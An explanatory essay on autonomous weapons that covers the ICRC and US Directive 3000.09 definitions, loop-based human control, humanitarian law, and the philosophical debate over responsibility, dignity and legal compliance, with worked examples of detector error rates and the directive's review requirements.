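# Human control over autonomous weapons, and which military AI capabilities arrive first

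## What counts as an autonomous weapon, and what human control means

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Simple versions are old. Naval mines work this way, and warships have carried automatic guns against incoming missiles since the 1970s. Newer systems include small drones with cameras and image-recognition software, which could attack vehicles and people in a similar way, and programs that find and rank targets for human operators to attack.

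States have argued for more than ten years about how much control people must have over autonomous weapons, mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty whose 128 parties decide by consensus. The weapons are usually called "lethal autonomous weapons systems", or LAWS, there. In November 2026 the parties agreed to spend two years drafting an instrument but left open whether it will be legally binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). There is also a forecasting question about which military uses of AI will become available first, and when.

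The debates about human control over autonomous weapons and about which military AI capabilities will arrive first both use loosely defined terms. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, complains that nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means, even as the Pentagon pushes AI into its arsenal. "Human in the loop" and "available" are defined almost as loosely.

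### The steps of an attack

To destroy a tank sheltering in a tree line near a village, a brigade needs people or machines to find the tank, identify it, track it, decide to attack, strike, and then assess the result.

Finding a target is largely a matter of sifting through data. Drones and satellites collect more pictures than analysts can look at, and software can pick out the objects shaped like vehicles. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the very different systems grouped together as military AI, describes models that recognise tanks, aircraft and soldiers in live sensor feeds, and others that search radar signals, phone calls and social media posts. Identification is harder than it sounds. Software can classify an object as probably a tank of a certain model, but a picture may not show whether the crew has abandoned it or wants to surrender.

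Tracking software can then hold on to the tank while it moves. The decision covers whether to attack, when, and with what. Software can also help with this by generating and ranking options. Wood and colleagues place this work in the "decide" phase of the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act), American colonel John Boyd's model of decision-making. During the strike, software can time the shot and provide terminal guidance, steering a drone or missile through the last stretch to its target. Afterwards, image recognition can compare pictures taken before and after the strike, and someone decides whether to fire again.

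A weapon can therefore use software, including AI, at every step without being autonomous. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, lists the jobs that software may do in a weapon that still counts as "semi-autonomous". The software may find, track and identify possible targets, point them out to the operator, prioritize the selected ones, time the shot and home in. The operator only has to keep control of the choice of target.

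### Two definitions

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of armed conflict, defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention (*Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, 2025). After a person activates the weapon, its sensors measure things like heat, shape, speed or a radar signal. The weapon compares these measurements with what the ICRC calls a "target profile", a generalised description such as the infrared signature of a type of military vehicle, and a match triggers the strike.

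The mechanism matters less than its consequence for the user. ICRC policy adviser Neil Davison stresses in the organisation's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* that the person who activates the weapon does not know specifically who or what it will strike, nor precisely where or when. The ICRC (2026) kept this point in its most recent wording, from March. The definition does not require AI, so a weapon triggered by a pressure plate can meet it.

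The American definition is close to this. An autonomous weapon is one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The wording dates from 2012, though the older text said "human operator". Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out that the new directive drops "human" but defines an operator as a person, so the change seems to have little effect. A weapon that can select and engage targets on its own still counts as autonomous even if an operator can override it. In September 2026 the government experts who prepare the CCW talks agreed on a similar description, which covers weapons that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention by the person operating them.

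Much depends on what "select" means, and the directive is exact about this. An operator may select an individual target or a "specific target group", for example one particular formation of tanks, but not a class of targets, such as every tank of a given model. If the brigade sends its weapon against the tank in the tree line, the weapon is semi-autonomous. The same weapon, with no change to its hardware, is autonomous if the brigade sends it to the district to hit whatever tanks of that model it finds there.

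The ICRC counts mines as unsophisticated autonomous weapons because a vehicle or a person sets them off after someone has laid them. The directive excludes mines from its scope, although its own definition fits them rather well. So a Red Cross lawyer who says that autonomous weapons have already done great harm to civilians and an American official who says that they have not may be counting different weapons.

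### Five systems on the scale

The table compares five systems by which decisions a person makes and which are left to the machine. A loitering munition is a warhead-carrying drone that circles over an area until a target appears and then dives on it.

| System | A person settles | The machine settles | ICRC | US directive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-vehicle mine | Where and when to lay it | Which vehicle sets it off, and when | Autonomous | Outside its scope |
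| Ship's missile defence | When to switch it on, and whether to halt it | Which incoming objects to shoot at | Autonomous | Autonomous, operator-supervised |
| Loitering munition in a search mode | Area, duration, type of target | Which object of that type to hit | Autonomous | Autonomous |
| Drone with terminal guidance | The target | The flight path over the last stretch | Not autonomous | Semi-autonomous |
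| Target-recommending program | Whether to attack, and what | Which candidates appear, and in what order | Decision support, not a weapon | Outside its scope, unless part of a weapon system |

The third row includes the words "in a search mode" because with some loitering munitions, an operator watches the video and picks each target. The ICRC therefore counts only "certain" loitering munitions as autonomous weapons, along with other weapons that have an autonomous mode.

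Terminal guidance, which lets a drone finish its attack after the radio link to the pilot has failed, causes the most confusion. If the pilot has chosen the target and the software only tracks it, the drone is not autonomous under either definition. But if the target is a tank that disappears behind smoke, and the software picks up the next tank-shaped object it sees, the drone has selected a target. Homing missiles that lock on after launch raise the same difficulty. Under the directive, they remain semi-autonomous if the crew's procedures make it as likely as possible that only the chosen targets are in view when the seeker switches on. Someone who applied the ICRC's test strictly might not accept this, because other targets could still be in view.

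The last row is a decision support system, software that finds, ranks or recommends while a person formally decides. Militaries have had such systems since the 1970s. The early ones ran on hand-written decision trees, while current ones learn patterns from data. Wood and colleagues give the example of MetaConstellation, a product of the American company Palantir, which merges data from satellites, radars, acoustic detectors, ships' identification signals and social media. Palantir claims that it can alert users when conditions they have set are met and answer questions in plain English. MetaConstellation does not fire weapons, so it falls outside most of the legal debate about autonomous weapons, even though a program of this kind could shape many more attacks than a mine does.

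Militaries currently use autonomous weapons more narrowly than the term suggests. The ICRC wrote in October 2025 that forces generally use them only against objects such as missiles, radars and warships, mostly in places with no civilians or where barriers keep civilians out, and that a human operator supervises almost all of these weapons in real time. Mines are the exception. The ICRC also reported that militaries were investing in swarms (many uncrewed vehicles that coordinate with each other) and in weapons for a wider range of targets, which would erode those limits.

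### In, on and out of the loop

People often describe the human role in terms of a loop. A person is in the loop if they must approve each attack, and on the loop if they watch and can stop it. Humans are out of the loop if no one can step in before the attack happens. A crew is normally on the loop with its ship's missile defence, and humans are out of the loop with a mine. The pilot of the drone with terminal guidance is in the loop when choosing the target, but if the link then fails, humans are out of the loop because no one can call the drone back.

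These terms are handy but less informative than they seem, because they don't specify how much time, information or authority to refuse a person has. For example, two officers who each approve a strike on a house are both in the loop. The first has followed the video for two days, knows who lives there and can refuse without consequences. The second receives an address and a score from a program, has twenty seconds to decide, and must justify every refusal to an impatient superior.

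Time is the easiest of these to quantify. A missile that flies at 300 metres a second covers its last two kilometres in less than seven seconds. A sailor on the loop can hardly examine the target in that time, so the decision that matters is the earlier one to switch the system on. This may be good enough for a gun that shoots at missiles over open water, but it would be a poor arrangement in a street.

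The software that supplies information also shapes it. Wood and colleagues worry that the way a program frames the options can crowd out other considerations and feed both automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's advice despite information that should raise doubts) and action bias (the urge to act rather than wait). Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control*, an article for a military readership, recommends designing and using autonomous systems at human speed where necessary, and training users to understand both the weapon and the place where they use it. The article also states that human input in earlier phases cannot replace control while the weapon is in use.

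### Three rules of humanitarian law

Timing matters because international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, applies to the people who plan and launch attacks, whatever weapon they use. Three of its rules come up often.

Distinction means attacking only fighters and military objects. Civilians may not be attacked except while they take a direct part in the fighting. Soldiers who have surrendered or are too badly hurt to fight are also protected. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. The test is what the attacker could reasonably foresee beforehand, not how the attack turned out. Precautions require attackers to do what is feasible to check that the target is a military one, choose weapons and methods that spare civilians, give warning where circumstances permit, and call the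 attack off if it becomes clear that the target is wrong or the harm would be excessive.

Each rule depends on facts that can change within minutes. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian truck, which is a lawful target while an army uses it to carry soldiers to the front, but not afterwards. A soldier who lays down his rifle and raises his hands may look to a sensor much like one who is about to aim it. The status of a warship or a military radar is more stable, because it is military by nature and few civilian objects resemble it.

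With an ordinary weapon, a person can weigh such facts against a particular target shortly before firing. On the ICRC's reading of the law, a person using an autonomous weapon has to weigh them at activation, for every strike the weapon might make across the whole area and for the whole time it is active. The ICRC treats each strike as an attack that begins when a human activates the weapon, though lawyers disagree about what counts as one "attack" and when it starts. On its reading, a person could do this weighing for a weapon active for ten minutes over open sea, but not for one active for a week over a city, because they could not foresee what it would meet.

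### Control and judgment

"Meaningful human control" is one of two competing standards for what people must do under these rules, and perhaps beyond them. Many states and campaigners want it written into law. Roughly, it requires a person to understand an attack, decide on it and answer for it, but its exact content is disputed. On a strict reading, close to that of the Grounded Curiosity article, someone must be able to exercise control while the weapon operates. A looser reading accepts limits that people set in advance. The same article cites a 2020 report by the ICRC and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, which set out three types of control to use in combination, including limits on the weapon's parameters, such as the type of target. The ICRC has since also stressed limiting the number of strikes, the duration and the area, and keeping the weapon away from civilians.

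American policy, in different words, requires weapons designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Officials treat "appropriate" as a flexible term whose meaning can vary by weapon. People may exercise that judgment when they decide which weapon to send, where, and for what purpose, without having to approve each attack.

The standard still sets some specific requirements. A weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area that the commander intended. If it can't, it must break off the attack or ask the operator for more input. Trained operators must be able to understand its displays and switch its functions off. Senior officials must also approve many autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding.

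A commander might send a loitering munition over ten square kilometres of front for one hour, without a radio link, to attack any tank of one model. She has studied the area, has good reason to think that the villagers have left, and knows how the weapon did in its tests. The American standard could allow this, but a strict version of meaningful human control would not, because no one controls the weapon once it is in the air. The looser version might allow it, in which case the two standards would nearly agree. They differ here over whether a decision made beforehand, however careful, is enough.

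### Stages of arrival

Forecasts can be ambiguous because a military capability can "arrive" in several senses. It is demonstrated when it has worked in a test. It is fielded when units have it. The directive defines fielding as making a weapon available for operational use, rather than for testing, exercises or experiments, however the military acquired it. It is used at scale when it is a routine part of operations. Years can pass between these stages, and some capabilities are never fielded.

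Software that helps people choose targets has probably reached the last stage. Homeland Security Newswire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* cites US Central Command's claim that American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of their campaign against Iran in early 2026. The article says AI-assisted systems helped make that pace possible.

The same article describes two possible uses of drones that choose their own targets with no one able to intervene. In an account that surfaced in June 2026, a Ukrainian developer described ten such drones in combat. In July 2026, a Russian drone that apparently had no antenna through which anyone could have steered it killed three civilians. Neither case is proven. Even if both accounts are right, they show only that such attacks are possible, not that ordinary units stock these drones or that armies routinely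 rely on them. One forecaster could therefore say that the capability is already here and another that it is ten years off, and they might not disagree, because the first could mean a demonstration and the second routine use.

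## The moral and legal arguments over human control

Some objections to autonomous weapons concern mistakes that better software could eventually prevent, such as taking farmers for soldiers. Others concern the lack of a human decision to kill, which better software would not change. One way to tell the two apart is to imagine a weapon that never strikes a protected person and never causes excessive harm, and to ask which objections would still apply.

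Wood and colleagues complain that most critics of AI weapons object to "AI" in general, although an objection to one type of system often does not apply to another. They add that a system's design rarely settles whether its use is permissible, and that the context and the limits on its use usually matter far more.

### Who answers for the deaths

The philosopher Robert Sparrow gave the responsibility argument its best-known form. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an aircraft run by advanced AI that deliberately bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their weapons. Nothing has malfunctioned and nobody gave a bad order. The machine had its reasons, perhaps that guarding prisoners would cost too much. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, and Sparrow asks who should face it here. His argument runs roughly like this:

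1. An army fights justly only if someone can fairly answer for the people it kills.
2. The programmers cannot fairly answer for what a machine does after it has learned from experience, unless they were negligent or hid its limits.
3. The commander cannot either, because orders influence such a machine without determining what it does.
4. The machine cannot, because nobody could punish it.
5. So it is wrong to send such machines to war.

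Sparrow argues that a person must be responsible for killings in war. Killing an enemy and leaving nobody to answer for it treats him like vermin, and his family deserves to know who killed him and why. Sparrow also makes the practical argument that courts could not prosecute war crimes without identifying the culprits.

Sparrow also argues against punishing the machine. He assumes that punishment has to make the offender suffer, and in a way that would move us to pity if the offender turned out to be innocent. Cutting a robot's wages or dismantling it would not do that. A robot that could suffer in that way would be a moral person, so sending it to die in place of a soldier would only replace one person's death with another's. Sparrow compares the machines he has in mind to child soldiers, who make decisions that their officers do not fully control but are too young to bear the blame.

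One reply is that the commander is responsible, just as officers who fire long-range artillery answer for the shells they know will land off target. Sparrow accepts this for the autonomous weapons that existed when he wrote. He denies that it extends to more advanced ones, because they would pick their own targets rather than merely miss, and the officer would be blamed for choices she did not make.

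Sparrow seems to reach this conclusion too quickly. The officer still decides whether to send the weapon, where, and for how long. If tests have shown that it sometimes attacks people who are surrendering, she can fairly be held responsible for taking that risk. Responsibility is harder to assign when a weapon with an excellent record does something no test gave anyone reason to expect. Perhaps nobody is to blame then. But Sparrow allows for accidents in war, and he rules out a weapon only if it is *typically* impossible to hold anyone responsible for the casualties it causes. His objection therefore depends largely on how often such unexpected failures would occur, which a thought experiment can't establish.

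Other philosophers have attacked different steps. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, agree with Sparrow that someone must be responsible, but they think that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept "blank check" responsibility in advance for whatever the machine does. This would guarantee that someone answers for each death, but it is less clear that it would be fair, since a general who promises to take the blame for something she could not foresee is acting more like an insurer than a culprit. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, an article in the journal that published Sparrow's, contends that his argument presupposes something incoherent. The argument does apply only to a narrow range of machines, those independent enough to free their makers and users from blame but not so independent that they become blameworthy themselves. Sparrow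 admits that this range is fuzzy at both ends.

The legal question of who is responsible is more tractable than the moral one. In a 2013 report to the UN Human Rights Council, Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, considered who could be held liable. A commander is criminally liable for a subordinate's crime if she knew or should have known it was coming and failed to prevent it, or if she did not punish it afterwards. If the subordinate is a machine, officers may not understand its software well enough for a court to say that they should have known. Victims could sue the manufacturer instead, but they would have to do so in a foreign country, often without money, over a product that no single engineer fully understands.

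Heyns also lists possible remedies. States could assign responsibility before each use, split it among several people, or rely more on state liability. They could require recording devices on the weapon and a review of the footage after every lethal use. Such recordings might even make it easier to establish accountability for a robot's actions than for those of a platoon, whose members may all tell the same false story. None of these measures needs an engineering breakthrough, and they would close much of the legal gap if states adopted them.

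A perfect machine would weaken the responsibility argument considerably. It would never bomb the surrendering column, so there would be no crime to prosecute. Someone would still have to answer for the lawful killings, but the commander could fairly be held responsible for those because the weapon would do what she intended. The argument is strongest against weapons that are capable enough to surprise their users but too unreliable to trust. It can also apply where a person makes the final decision. Sparrow describes a fighter pilot whose display marks aircraft as friend or foe based on an AI's analysis, and asks whether we can still blame the pilot if the marking is wrong.

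### A person who weighs the life

The dignity argument does not depend on anything going wrong. Its two main sources are Heyns's report and an article by the philosopher of technology Peter Asaro, a co-founder of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control. In outline:

1. A killing in war is legitimate only if someone has considered whether it is justified.
2. This consideration takes human judgement, which software does not have, however accurately it sorts targets.
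3. An officer may pass the decision only to another responsible person, whom she must then supervise.
4. So nobody may leave the decision to use lethal force to a machine.

Asaro (2012), in *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, compares letting a machine make life-and-death decisions to letting a program decide a trial. The program might reach the same verdicts as a jury, perhaps with fewer mistakes, but the accused has a right to question the rules and to appeal to the understanding of other people. He separates the empirical question of whether a machine could make acceptable decisions about life and death from the moral question of whether it ought to make them. He wants an informed and considered human decision for every use of force. The person deciding needs training, information and time to deliberate, and must be accountable. Someone who merely approves a list of targets on a screen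 may be no better than an automaton.

Heyns argues that a human being must take responsibility for each life lost, so no level of technical competence could justify handing the decision to a machine. "War without reflection is mechanical slaughter," he told the Human Rights Council, according to UN News' *UN human rights expert urges global pause in creation of robots*. He also argues that soldiers sometimes do better than the law demands, for example by sparing an enemy they could lawfully shoot, which a machine built to meet the legal minimum would never do. In *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life*, Heyns (2017) later based the case on the rights to life and dignity, with emphasis on the African human rights system.

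*Crimes of Dispassion*, an article on autonomous weapons and systematic killing, argues that these weapons dehumanise the people who use them as well as the people they kill. It argues that official authorisation and routine wear down moral restraint, and that automation strengthens both effects. This is partly a psychological prediction, which evidence could confirm or refute.

The standard reply to the dignity argument is that people in war seldom receive the consideration the argument requires. An artillery crew fires at map coordinates without seeing the people under the shells, and nobody weighs their lives one by one. Sparrow's version of the objection, in *Robots and Respect*, is that autonomous weapons, unlike accepted ones, fail to convey respect for enemy soldiers or even convey disrespect. A 2016 response in the same journal, also called *Robots and Respect*, argues that this difference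 is illusory and so cannot support a moral distinction.

Other critics think the debate relies too heavily on the word "dignity". *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity* (Sharkey, 2018) reviews their objections. The German philosopher Dieter Birnbacher ties dignity to a short list of individual rights, such as the right not to be severely humiliated, and denies that death by machine is demeaning in itself. He thinks living under such weapons could cause civilians enough dread to violate their dignity, but missiles and remotely piloted drones can do the same. Sharkey opposes autonomous weapons but concludes that they are not unique in offending dignity and that campaigners should not rely on the dignity argument alone.

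Defenders can respond to the artillery reply in two ways. They can accept the comparison where it fits and condemn the other weapons too. Heyns counts the absence of a human decision among the reasons states banned landmines, and Sparrow says something similar about anti-personnel mines. Or they can reject the comparison, because the artillery officer has at least decided to attack a particular place at a particular time, based on what she knows about it, whereas someone who sends out a searching drone may not know what it will attack or whether it will attack at all.

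The second answer looks better, but it requires only a decision about each *attack*, since no artillery officer makes a decision about each *person*. A commander who has studied ten square kilometres of front and sends a loitering munition over it for one hour could therefore say that she has made such a decision. Asaro would reject this because she did not consider the particular lives at stake, but it is hard to see how he could do so without also rejecting a good deal of ordinary shelling.

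Of the main objections, this one most clearly applies even to a weapon that makes no mistakes, but that is also when acting on it would do the most harm. If such a weapon killed fewer civilians than soldiers would, more civilians would die under a ban. Asaro proposes using the software as an adviser. If it can tell civilians from fighters better than any soldier can, a soldier can use its assessment and then decide. That would often preserve both the software's accuracy and the human decision, but only where there is time and a working radio link. Even then, when the software is much more accurate than the soldier, her disagreements with it will usually be mistakes, so she does best by agreeing every time, and it becomes harder to say what her decision adds.

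The dignity argument concerns decisions to kill people, so it does not apply to a ship's gun that shoots down missiles. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots draws the same line in its briefing *Targeting people and digital dehumanisation*, which calls for a ban on autonomous weapons designed or used to target humans. A tank is a harder case, because the weapon's target profile describes a vehicle but the strike kills the crew.

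### Can software apply the law?

The legal-compliance argument is that armed forces may use a weapon only where they can respect distinction, proportionality and precautions. Applying those rules means reading people's intentions and weighing values while the situation changes. Software cannot do this, the argument goes, so forces may not leave these judgments to it.

Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) argues that a frightened civilian and a threatening fighter may look alike to anyone who cannot tell what they intend. It also invokes the Martens Clause, an old provision of humanitarian law that appeals to "the dictates of public conscience". This second argument is a moral objection in legal form, and better sensors would not resolve it.

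Asaro shows how much interpretation the principle of distinction can require. The ICRC's guidance sets three tests for whether a civilian is taking a direct part in hostilities and so loses protection. The act must be likely to harm one side's military operations, injure protected people or damage protected objects. It must cause that harm directly, in one causal step or as an integral part of a coordinated operation. It must also be designed to cause that harm in support of one side and against the other. A man carrying a crate towards a trench at night might be bringing ammunition to a crew in the middle of a fight, selling food, or delivering bandages for the wounded. A camera can detect the man and the crate, but that isn't enough to apply any of the three tests.

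Amanda Sharkey, following the roboticist Noel Sharkey, divides proportionality into an easier and a harder part. For the easier part, software could plausibly estimate the harm from different munitions near a school and choose the one that would hurt the fewest children. The harder part is deciding whether the military gain justifies any attack near the school. Heyns notes that a target's value changes from moment to moment, and that lawyers explain the rule with phrases like "good faith" and "the reasonable military commander", which nobody has yet turned into code.

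The American roboticist Ronald Arkin made the best-known case for autonomous weapons. As Asaro and Heyns report his argument, soldiers panic, take revenge and shoot first because they are afraid to die. A robot has no life to protect, so its designers can have it approach an unknown person and fire only after that person has fired. Arkin proposed an "ethical governor", software that encodes humanitarian law, the rules of engagement and the commander's orders as constraints and blocks any action that breaks them. Heyns notes that if the technology worked better than soldiers do, there might even be a duty to use it, much as some human rights groups have argued that forces with precise bombs should use them instead of less precise ones.

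The comparison with frightened soldiers is fair up to a point, since the law does not demand perfection from soldiers and it would be strange to demand it from machines. But a governor relies on the rest of the software to identify targets, so if the classifier labels a farmer as a fighter, the governor treats the farmer as a lawful target. Asaro also points out that a remotely operated weapon removes the soldier from danger, and from much of the fear, while a person still decides. Part of Arkin's humanitarian gain therefore comes from distance and does not require autonomy.

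Heyns concludes that whether an autonomous weapon can comply with the law depends on the situation. A weapon that only returns fire on a traditional battlefield might comply, while one that has to tell a civilian carrying a large piece of metal from a fighter in plain clothes might not.

According to the ICRC's 2025 reading, the duty to apply the law falls on the person who activates the weapon, not on its software. This makes Arkin's governor less important and the weapon's surroundings more important.

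Arithmetic shows why the surroundings matter. Suppose an area contains 1,000 people, 50 of whom are combatants. A detector flags 95% of the combatants and wrongly flags 5% of the civilians. On average, it flags 47.5 combatants (95% of 50) and 47.5 civilians (5% of 950). Half of the people it flags are civilians, even though someone might advertise it as "95% accurate".

If *p* is the share of combatants in the population, *s* the share of combatants the detector flags and *f* the share of civilians it flags by mistake, the chance that a flagged person is a combatant is *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*). The table shows results for the same detector in different places, and then with a second sensor that has the same error rates and must agree before the system flags anyone.

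| Combatants per 1,000 people | Sensors | Combatants flagged | Civilians flagged | Correct flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | One | 47.5 | 47.5 | 50% |
| 5 | One | 4.75 | 49.75 | 9% |
| 500 | One | 475 | 25 | 95% |
| 50 | Two, with independent errors | 45.1 | 2.4 | 95% |
| 50 | Two, with half of the false alarms shared | 45.1 | 23.75 | 66% |

In a village with five fighters, more than 90% of the people the device flags as fighters are civilians. On a stretch of front where half the people are soldiers, 95% of its flags are correct. A test result from one place is therefore a poor guide to the device's accuracy in another unless the mix of people in each is known.

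A second sensor helps a great deal if it fails for different reasons from the first, as a radio detector paired with a camera might. If both sensors are cameras that mistake a shovel for a rifle, the second helps less, and in the worst case it adds nothing. Adding a second sensor also raises the share of real fighters missed, in this example from five per cent to about ten.

A human sentry with the same error rates would be wrong just as often, and a fair comparison would require measuring the sentry's error rates in the same village. The sentry may have other information, such as who lives in which house or that there is a funeral that day. Even when the detector correctly flags a combatant, an attack may be unlawful, because nobody may attack a combatant who is wounded or surrendering.

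The compliance argument depends more on technical limits than the others do, because a perfect machine would by definition comply with the law. Asaro resists this conclusion. He thinks that the law presupposes human agents and that a duty to consider a life is more than a rule for sorting people, but this reasoning returns to the dignity argument.

### What control would have to be

Anyone at least partly convinced by these objections still needs to know what would satisfy them. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) try to turn the slogan "meaningful human control" into requirements for designers. They start by observing that a person can be in the loop but control very little, like someone who presses a button by reflex when a light comes on.

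Their account builds on a theory of free will. The philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza hold that people can be responsible for their actions even if those actions have ordinary causes, provided that they have the right kind of rational control over them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this idea to actions that people carry out through machines. It follows that handing a task to a machine does not by itself dissolve anyone's responsibility, which is where they part ways with Sparrow. They propose two necessary conditions:

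- *Tracking*: the system can respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it.
- *Tracing*: it is always possible to trace the outcome back to at least one person along the chain of design and operation. This has to be someone who understood what the system could do and the moral stakes of using it.

For example, a drone pilot might spot a tank in a tree line near a village and start an attack. Jamming might then cut the link twenty seconds before impact, leaving software to steer the drone the rest of the way.

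The brigade's reasons are to destroy the tank, spare the villagers and accept a surrender if the crew offers one. If the software can follow only the tank's outline, it responds only to the first of these reasons and so does poorly on tracking. It would continue the attack even if the crew climbed out with raised hands or a tractor pulled up beside the tank. The designers could add a detector for people in the open and have the drone veer off when it finds any. The brigade could also reduce the problem by allowing such attacks only from close range, so that the pilot's last look at the scene is never more than a few seconds old.

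Suppose smoke covers the tank and the drone hits the tractor. If the pilot had learned in training that the software can jump to another vehicle in smoke, and she attacked anyway, the strike traces to her. If her commander had read the test reports and withheld them, it traces to him. But perhaps nobody understood that this could happen. The engineers tested only in clear weather, the commander trusted the supplier, and the pilot believed the software would stay locked on the tank. Then the strike traces to no one who understood the risk, so the tracing condition fails, even though the pilot personally chose the target and approved the attack.

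These conditions identify the fault in such a case better than asking whether a human is in or on the loop, but they don't set a threshold. Every weapon fails to respond to some relevant facts, and the definition doesn't specify how many are too many. An army could also use tracing to find a scapegoat. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give a similar warning that holding people legally responsible when they lacked real control may be unfair and hard to enforce in court.

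Scholars also disagree over when control has to take place. Asaro and others insist that an operator must make a "near-time decision" to start each individual attack. The legal scholar Mark Roorda thinks that NATO's existing procedures for planning attacks and choosing weapons can be enough. The tracking and tracing conditions do not require a person at the final moment, so they could allow a perfect machine if someone properly understood it, though Asaro's standard would still forbid it.

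The ICRC takes a more practical approach. Its *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* (2018) held that law and ethics both require human control and urged states to limit autonomy. The ICRC has stressed limits on the type of target, the area, the duration and the number of strikes, which make it easier for the user to foresee what the weapon will do. Restricting targets to objects that are military by nature, such as radars, avoids most questions about intention. Keeping the area small and the duration short prevents the user's knowledge of the place from becoming outdated, and capping the number of strikes limits the damage if the user is wrong.

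Suppose that an average of one civilian vehicle that the software could mistake for a tank passes through each square kilometre every hour. A munition that searches ten square kilometres for an hour will come across about ten of them. If it searches two square kilometres for fifteen minutes, it will come across about one every two missions. The smaller area and shorter search reduce the opportunities for a mistaken strike twentyfold without any improvement to the software. A munition with a single warhead can also make at most one mistaken strike.

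Such limits answer the compliance argument and part of the responsibility argument. They do less to answer the dignity argument if the weapon still targets people, because nobody weighs the life of a person who enters the area while the weapon is active, even if the area is small.

### The case against a general requirement

Armed forces have practical reasons to resist any rule that a person must approve each attack, including the risk of jamming. Remote control needs a radio link, and Sparrow expected the enemy to attack that link early. If every weapon has to wait for permission, an enemy who cuts the links could disable all the weapons at once. Heyns also lists broken links among the reasons states would want autonomy.

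Jamming is a strong argument for letting a weapon finish an attack that a person has begun, but a weaker one for letting it find its own targets. If a pilot has chosen a tank before the link fails, terminal guidance can complete the attack despite the jamming, and a human has still made the decision. Jamming supports full autonomy only when the target is unknown at launch and the link is unlikely to work later, as in a search for mobile missile launchers far behind the front. Military necessity does not settle these cases, because under humanitarian law it permits the force needed for a legitimate military purpose but does not suspend the rules that protect civilians.

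Fast missiles pose a different problem because people are too slow to approve each shot. The case against requiring human approval here is close to conclusive, and few opponents of autonomous weapons contest it. Asaro thinks a treaty could debate exemptions for anti-missile defences and for reactive armour, the explosive plates on a tank that go off when something hits them. The targets are objects, and a sailor who switches the system on over open water can foresee roughly what it will shoot at. This justifies an exception that would be easy to write down, but it does not show that a person can be absent when the target is a man with a crate. Sparrow expected air combat to become so fast that only machines could react in time, and if he is right, the exception might grow.

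The last worry is that rivals will not comply. Sparrow, a critic of these weapons, predicted that once one country fields weapons that work without human oversight, all countries will have a powerful incentive to do the same. In 2012, the legal scholars Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman argued that a ban would be unworkable and ethically questionable, because autonomous weapons will arrive gradually but inevitably and some will be more precise than what they replace.

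Asaro replies that historians of technology find very little that was inevitable, and that a weapon can exist without its use becoming acceptable. He thinks the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions made it harder for companies to profit from these weapons and for armies to use them without repercussions, even though the treaties did not eliminate either weapon.

His examples are less reassuring than they look, because inspectors can find and count landmines, whereas a drone that needs a pilot's approval to attack may differ only in a setting from one that does not. Heyns also notes that autonomous weapons are harder to restrict because they combine technologies that have many other uses. A state that gives up autonomous attack could therefore struggle to tell whether its rival has done the same. This is a serious obstacle to a treaty covering every autonomous weapon, but it matters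 less for rules that a country would want to follow anyway, such as a time limit that also keeps a drone from flying back over the troops who launched it.

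## National rules, suppliers' limits and the treaty talks

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. General humanitarian law applies to them, but governments have written their own rules for their forces on who must approve such a weapon and how thoroughly it must be tested. The American rules are the best known and probably the most detailed that any government has published. Some companies that sell AI to armed forces have added their own conditions, and the CCW talks may one day produce international rules.

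### What the American directive requires

The American Directive 3000.09 sets a design standard for autonomous weapons, requires tests, and requires senior officials to review some weapons. It bans no type of weapon, although people sometimes cite it as a ban on weapons that attack without a person's approval. A weapon that meets these requirements may select and attack targets by itself, and the directive does not rule out people as targets.

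The central clause requires both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be designed to allow appropriate human judgment. The directive does not define "appropriate", set a minimum time for a decision, or list what an operator must know about a target. Another clause requires the people who authorise, direct or operate the weapons to take appropriate care and follow the law of war, treaties, safety rules and their rules of engagement, which are mostly duties they already had.

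The testing clauses are stricter. Developers must test the weapon in realistic conditions, against an adversary who adapts and tries to fool it, and must show that failures are unlikely and that their consequences would be limited. Anyone who later changes the software must test it again.

Senior officials must approve the weapon twice. Before development begins, it needs approval from the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. Government lawyers review the weapon at both stages. An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, operating environment, targets or expected countermeasures change substantially.

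Four groups of weapons skip the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode;
- weapons under an operator's supervision that defend crewed bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, and shoot only at objects;
- weapons under an operator's supervision that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels on operations, again only against objects;
- weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects, such as some jammers.

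A ship's missile defence therefore needs no special permission, but an autonomous weapon meant to attack people does. The broadest exemption is for semi-autonomous weapons, and it covers a drone with terminal guidance as long as its operator picks the target. Whether the operator picks an individual target or "specific target group", rather than a whole class of targets, can therefore decide whether three of the Pentagon's most senior officials review the weapon.

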